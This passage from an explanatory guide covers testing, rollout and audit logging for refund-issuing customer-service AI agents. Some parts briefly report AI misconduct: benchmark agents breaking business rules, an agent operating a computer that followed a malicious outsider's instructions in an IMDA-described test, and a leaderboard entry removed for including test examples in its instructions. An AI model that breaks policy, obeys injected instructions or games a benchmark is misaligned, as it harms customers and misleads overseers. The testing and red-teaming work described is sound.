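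Tests should also compare the final records with the correct ones. In one run of CRM-Agent-Bench, an agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply, its tool calls and their order all passed the checks. The mistake was visible only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

Some violations do far more harm than others. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give each run with a violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its worst violation. They then calculate:

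safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × their average severity)

Suppose 20 of the invented group's 1,000 test runs contain a violation, of which 16 are low in severity, three medium and one high. The average severity is 0.325, so the safety score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.325 = 0.9935. That score is close to perfect even if the high-severity violation sent Anna Weber's passport number to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare, severe violations. For the same reason, the group should examine every severe violation individually, whatever the average.

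### Why one successful run proves little

If an agent handles a certain refund correctly 95% of the time, the chance that eight independent runs all succeed is 0.95⁸, or 66%. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails half the time has a 50% chance of producing one. When customers expect reliable service every time, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends measuring pass^k, which is how often an agent succeeds in all of k attempts.

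Real tasks differ in difficulty, which complicates the calculation. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench. If it had the same chance of passing every task, it would have passed about 63% of them in all three rounds, but it passed 78%. Its failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, which a company could find and fix. However, 30 tasks had different outcomes between two rounds in which it passed exactly 480 tasks each. A company that compares only the totals before and after a change would miss such differences.

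A long series of runs without failures still leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 independent runs would all succeed about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). After 300 clean runs, the invented group can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A 1% rate would mean six wrong payments on its busy day with 600 refunds. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of clean runs, so it takes about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

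These runs also have to resemble real traffic. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models with five runs per task, five rewordings of each request and simulated technical faults. Results varied between identical runs, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. Most models performed well despite the faults, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Repeating one customer message 300 times would therefore reveal little about how the refund agent handles other messages.

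### Benchmarks of agents that follow company policy

τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench test described earlier, came from the software company Sierra in 2024. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbade it to cancel. An agent that followed the rules would have failed those tasks. On the 26 sound tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

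*TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton, removed one agent design's results in December 2025 because the design's instructions included examples from the test. The invented group's tests could have similar faults. Anthropic advises that two experts independently reach the same verdict on a task, and warns that a task no agent ever passes is usually broken.

Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in τ-bench's older areas on the first try, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. 𝜏-knowledge is a harder successor that tests customer service at a simulated bank with 698 documents, and a typical task requires information from about 19 of them. In March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try and 9.3% in all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later raised these figures to 37.4% and 20.6%. Qwen3.8 Max had the best score, 51.3%, in a separate and more recent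 run reported in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*.

Agents are improving even faster at office work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) introduced a test with 657 tasks in simulated versions of common business software. In July, every model broke business rules, and the best one achieved 48.6% of its objectives without a violation. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November, achieves 79.3%. It completes about 94% if violations are ignored, so breaking rules now lowers its score more than failing to finish the work does.

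CRM-Agent-Bench, published on 2 December, is closest to the invented group's situation. Success rates range from 64.3% to 83.6%, but the average for customer support is 56.4%. The sixteen systems tested don't include Gemini 4, so the best current models may do better.

These results can help the group choose a model, but they don't show whether the group's own payee check works. The group also needs tests in which stopping is the correct outcome. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gives agents tasks that they can complete only by breaking a rule, and prompts them to continue whenever they stop. The group could run a similar test with a refund that the refund agent has no authority to pay.

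Some surprising test results come from a fault in the policy. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a simulated airline's rules. The test counted the solution as a failure, although it was better for the customer. Someone should therefore read the records of failed runs before changing the agent.

Deliberately attacking a system, as Sistla and colleagues did with Tether, is a separate kind of test. IMDA describes a joint test by Google and Singaporean agencies in which an agent that operates a computer sometimes followed instructions from a malicious outside party. Passing such a test shows only that the system resisted the attacks the testers tried.

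### Releasing a change

Suppose the invented luxury brand wants to raise its cap on goodwill refunds from €200 to €250. The group leaves version 7 of the brand's policy unchanged and writes version 8, so that it can always tell which rules applied on a given day. It then releases the change in five steps:

1. A solver repeats the drafting checks for contradictory and unreachable rules on the complete set, then compares version 8 with version 7 action by action, as AWS's tool does. Here `issue_refund` should become more permissive for the luxury brand only.
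2. The group tests that the engine refuses a goodwill refund of €250.01, one of €220 from the budget brand and one of €250 to the wrong payee. It also tests that a justified refund of €250 goes through, because a rule that blocked everything would pass the other three tests.
3. Version 8 runs on live requests without controlling them, while version 7 still makes the decisions. Staff examine each case in which the two versions disagree.
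4. Version 8 takes effect for a tenth of the luxury brand's bookings in one country, then for all of them there, then everywhere. The group selects by booking, so that two requests on the same booking always fall under the same version.
5. If something goes wrong, the duty manager restores version 7.

The third step is slow for rare cases. If two requests a day fall between €200 and €250, collecting 300 of them takes five months. Replaying old cases is faster, but it can't show how an agent would have continued after a different decision.

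IMDA recommends limiting early releases to certain users, tools or systems. Singapore's Government Technology Agency began its rollout of coding agents with its own employees and low-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools. It built central logging and tested its controls before including other agencies.

Rolling back to version 7 stops further refunds of €250 but doesn't recover money the group has already paid. If the new version contains a requirement from a law that has just taken effect, the old version may be unlawful, so the group should send the affected cases to a person instead. Requests waiting for approval need to be checked again under the restored version.

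### When to test again

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes attaching an "invalidation list" to claims about an agent's reliability, which ties those claims to later changes. Nobody has yet shown that such profiles predict failures, but the idea is sensible. The invented group could use this list:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All runs of the whole system and all judged rules; tests of the policy engine alone remain valid |
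| New tool | Permissions, sequences and data flows that the tool could affect, after updating the inventory |
| New brand | The 18 new combinations, with up to 720 cells, and a sample for the existing brands |
| New or amended law | That jurisdiction's rules, with cases just before and after the starting date |
| New exception | The rule that it weakens, with cases just outside the exception and after its end date |

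IMDA also lists unusual behaviour, falling performance and changes in the business as reasons for a review. It recommends a light review for small edits to a prompt, a full review for a new model, and an immediate risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions.

A supplier may also change something without telling the group. A small nightly set of tests that the system normally passes can reveal this. Anthropic recommends that such a set have a pass rate of nearly 100%, so that a drop stands out.

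### A decision log for one refund

After all these changes, an auditor may ask why the group held Anna Weber's €1,900 package refund in June. The log entry could look like this invented example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Refund agent, for customer 1042: `issue_refund`, booking B7, 190,000 cents, 2 June, 10:14 |
| Attributes from the booking record | Luxury brand, German website, package tour, seller cancelled on 1 June, customer lived in Germany when booking, payee 1042 |
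| Attribute from the login | Customer 1042 |
| Policy layers | Group version 12, luxury brand version 7, Germany version 4, jurisdiction table version 9 |
| Software | Versions of the model, prompt, harness and policy engine |
| Rules that decided | `refund-cap` required a hold; the payee check found no mismatch |
| Decision | Hold for a person, conflict register entry 3, legal deadline 15 June |
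| Approval | Reviewer 17, 3 June, 09:20, after four minutes |
| Result | Paid, with the payment provider's reference number |

The auditor can load these versions, enter the recorded attributes and check that the engine again returns a hold. The log must contain the attribute values themselves, because Anna may move and staff may correct a booking. For a judged rule, the log must also contain the classifier's score and the threshold, since a second run might produce a different score. The group should repeat this check on a few random refunds each month, because missing fields are easier to add before a dispute.

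The log puts customers' privacy at risk. This one entry reveals where Anna lived, how much she spent and which trip she had planned, and thousands of entries would reveal the habits of regular customers. Most of the group's entries would be for lookups, and most of those need to include only the account, the booking number, the policy versions and the decision.

IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the records of problematic runs. If those records contain personal data, the group may be unable to delete data it no longer has a reason to keep. It could store the attribute values in a separate, restricted log, as Kaptein and colleagues suggest. It could then give that log a lawyer-approved deletion date and keep only the versions, rule names and decisions permanently. After that date, an auditor could still establish which rules applied but could no longer recalculate the decision.

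### Signs that the rules are failing

Exceptions tend to multiply when a rule no longer fits the business. If the invented luxury brand had four exceptions in spring and has 31 by autumn, staff are probably using them to avoid a rule that needs rewriting. Every exception needs an owner and an end date, or a temporary favour to one hotel partner may become permanent.

As with brands, a rise in missing values for any attribute is a warning. If the share of refunds without a country of residence rises from 0.2% to 3%, the group's defaults apply to fifteen times as many cases as before, perhaps because nobody entered a new product in the inventory.

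Falling review times suggest that reviewers have stopped reading what they approve, as does a batch of approvals within the same minute shortly before a deadline. Many refunds of €399 would suggest that somebody is keeping amounts just below a €400 limit.

A rule that never blocks anything may be working, or it may have stopped working months ago because somebody renamed a field or left the engine in observation mode. The group can check by sending a forbidden refund request to the gateway every morning, using a test account and no real money. If the engine doesn't block it, the security team should receive an alert and automatic refunds should stop.
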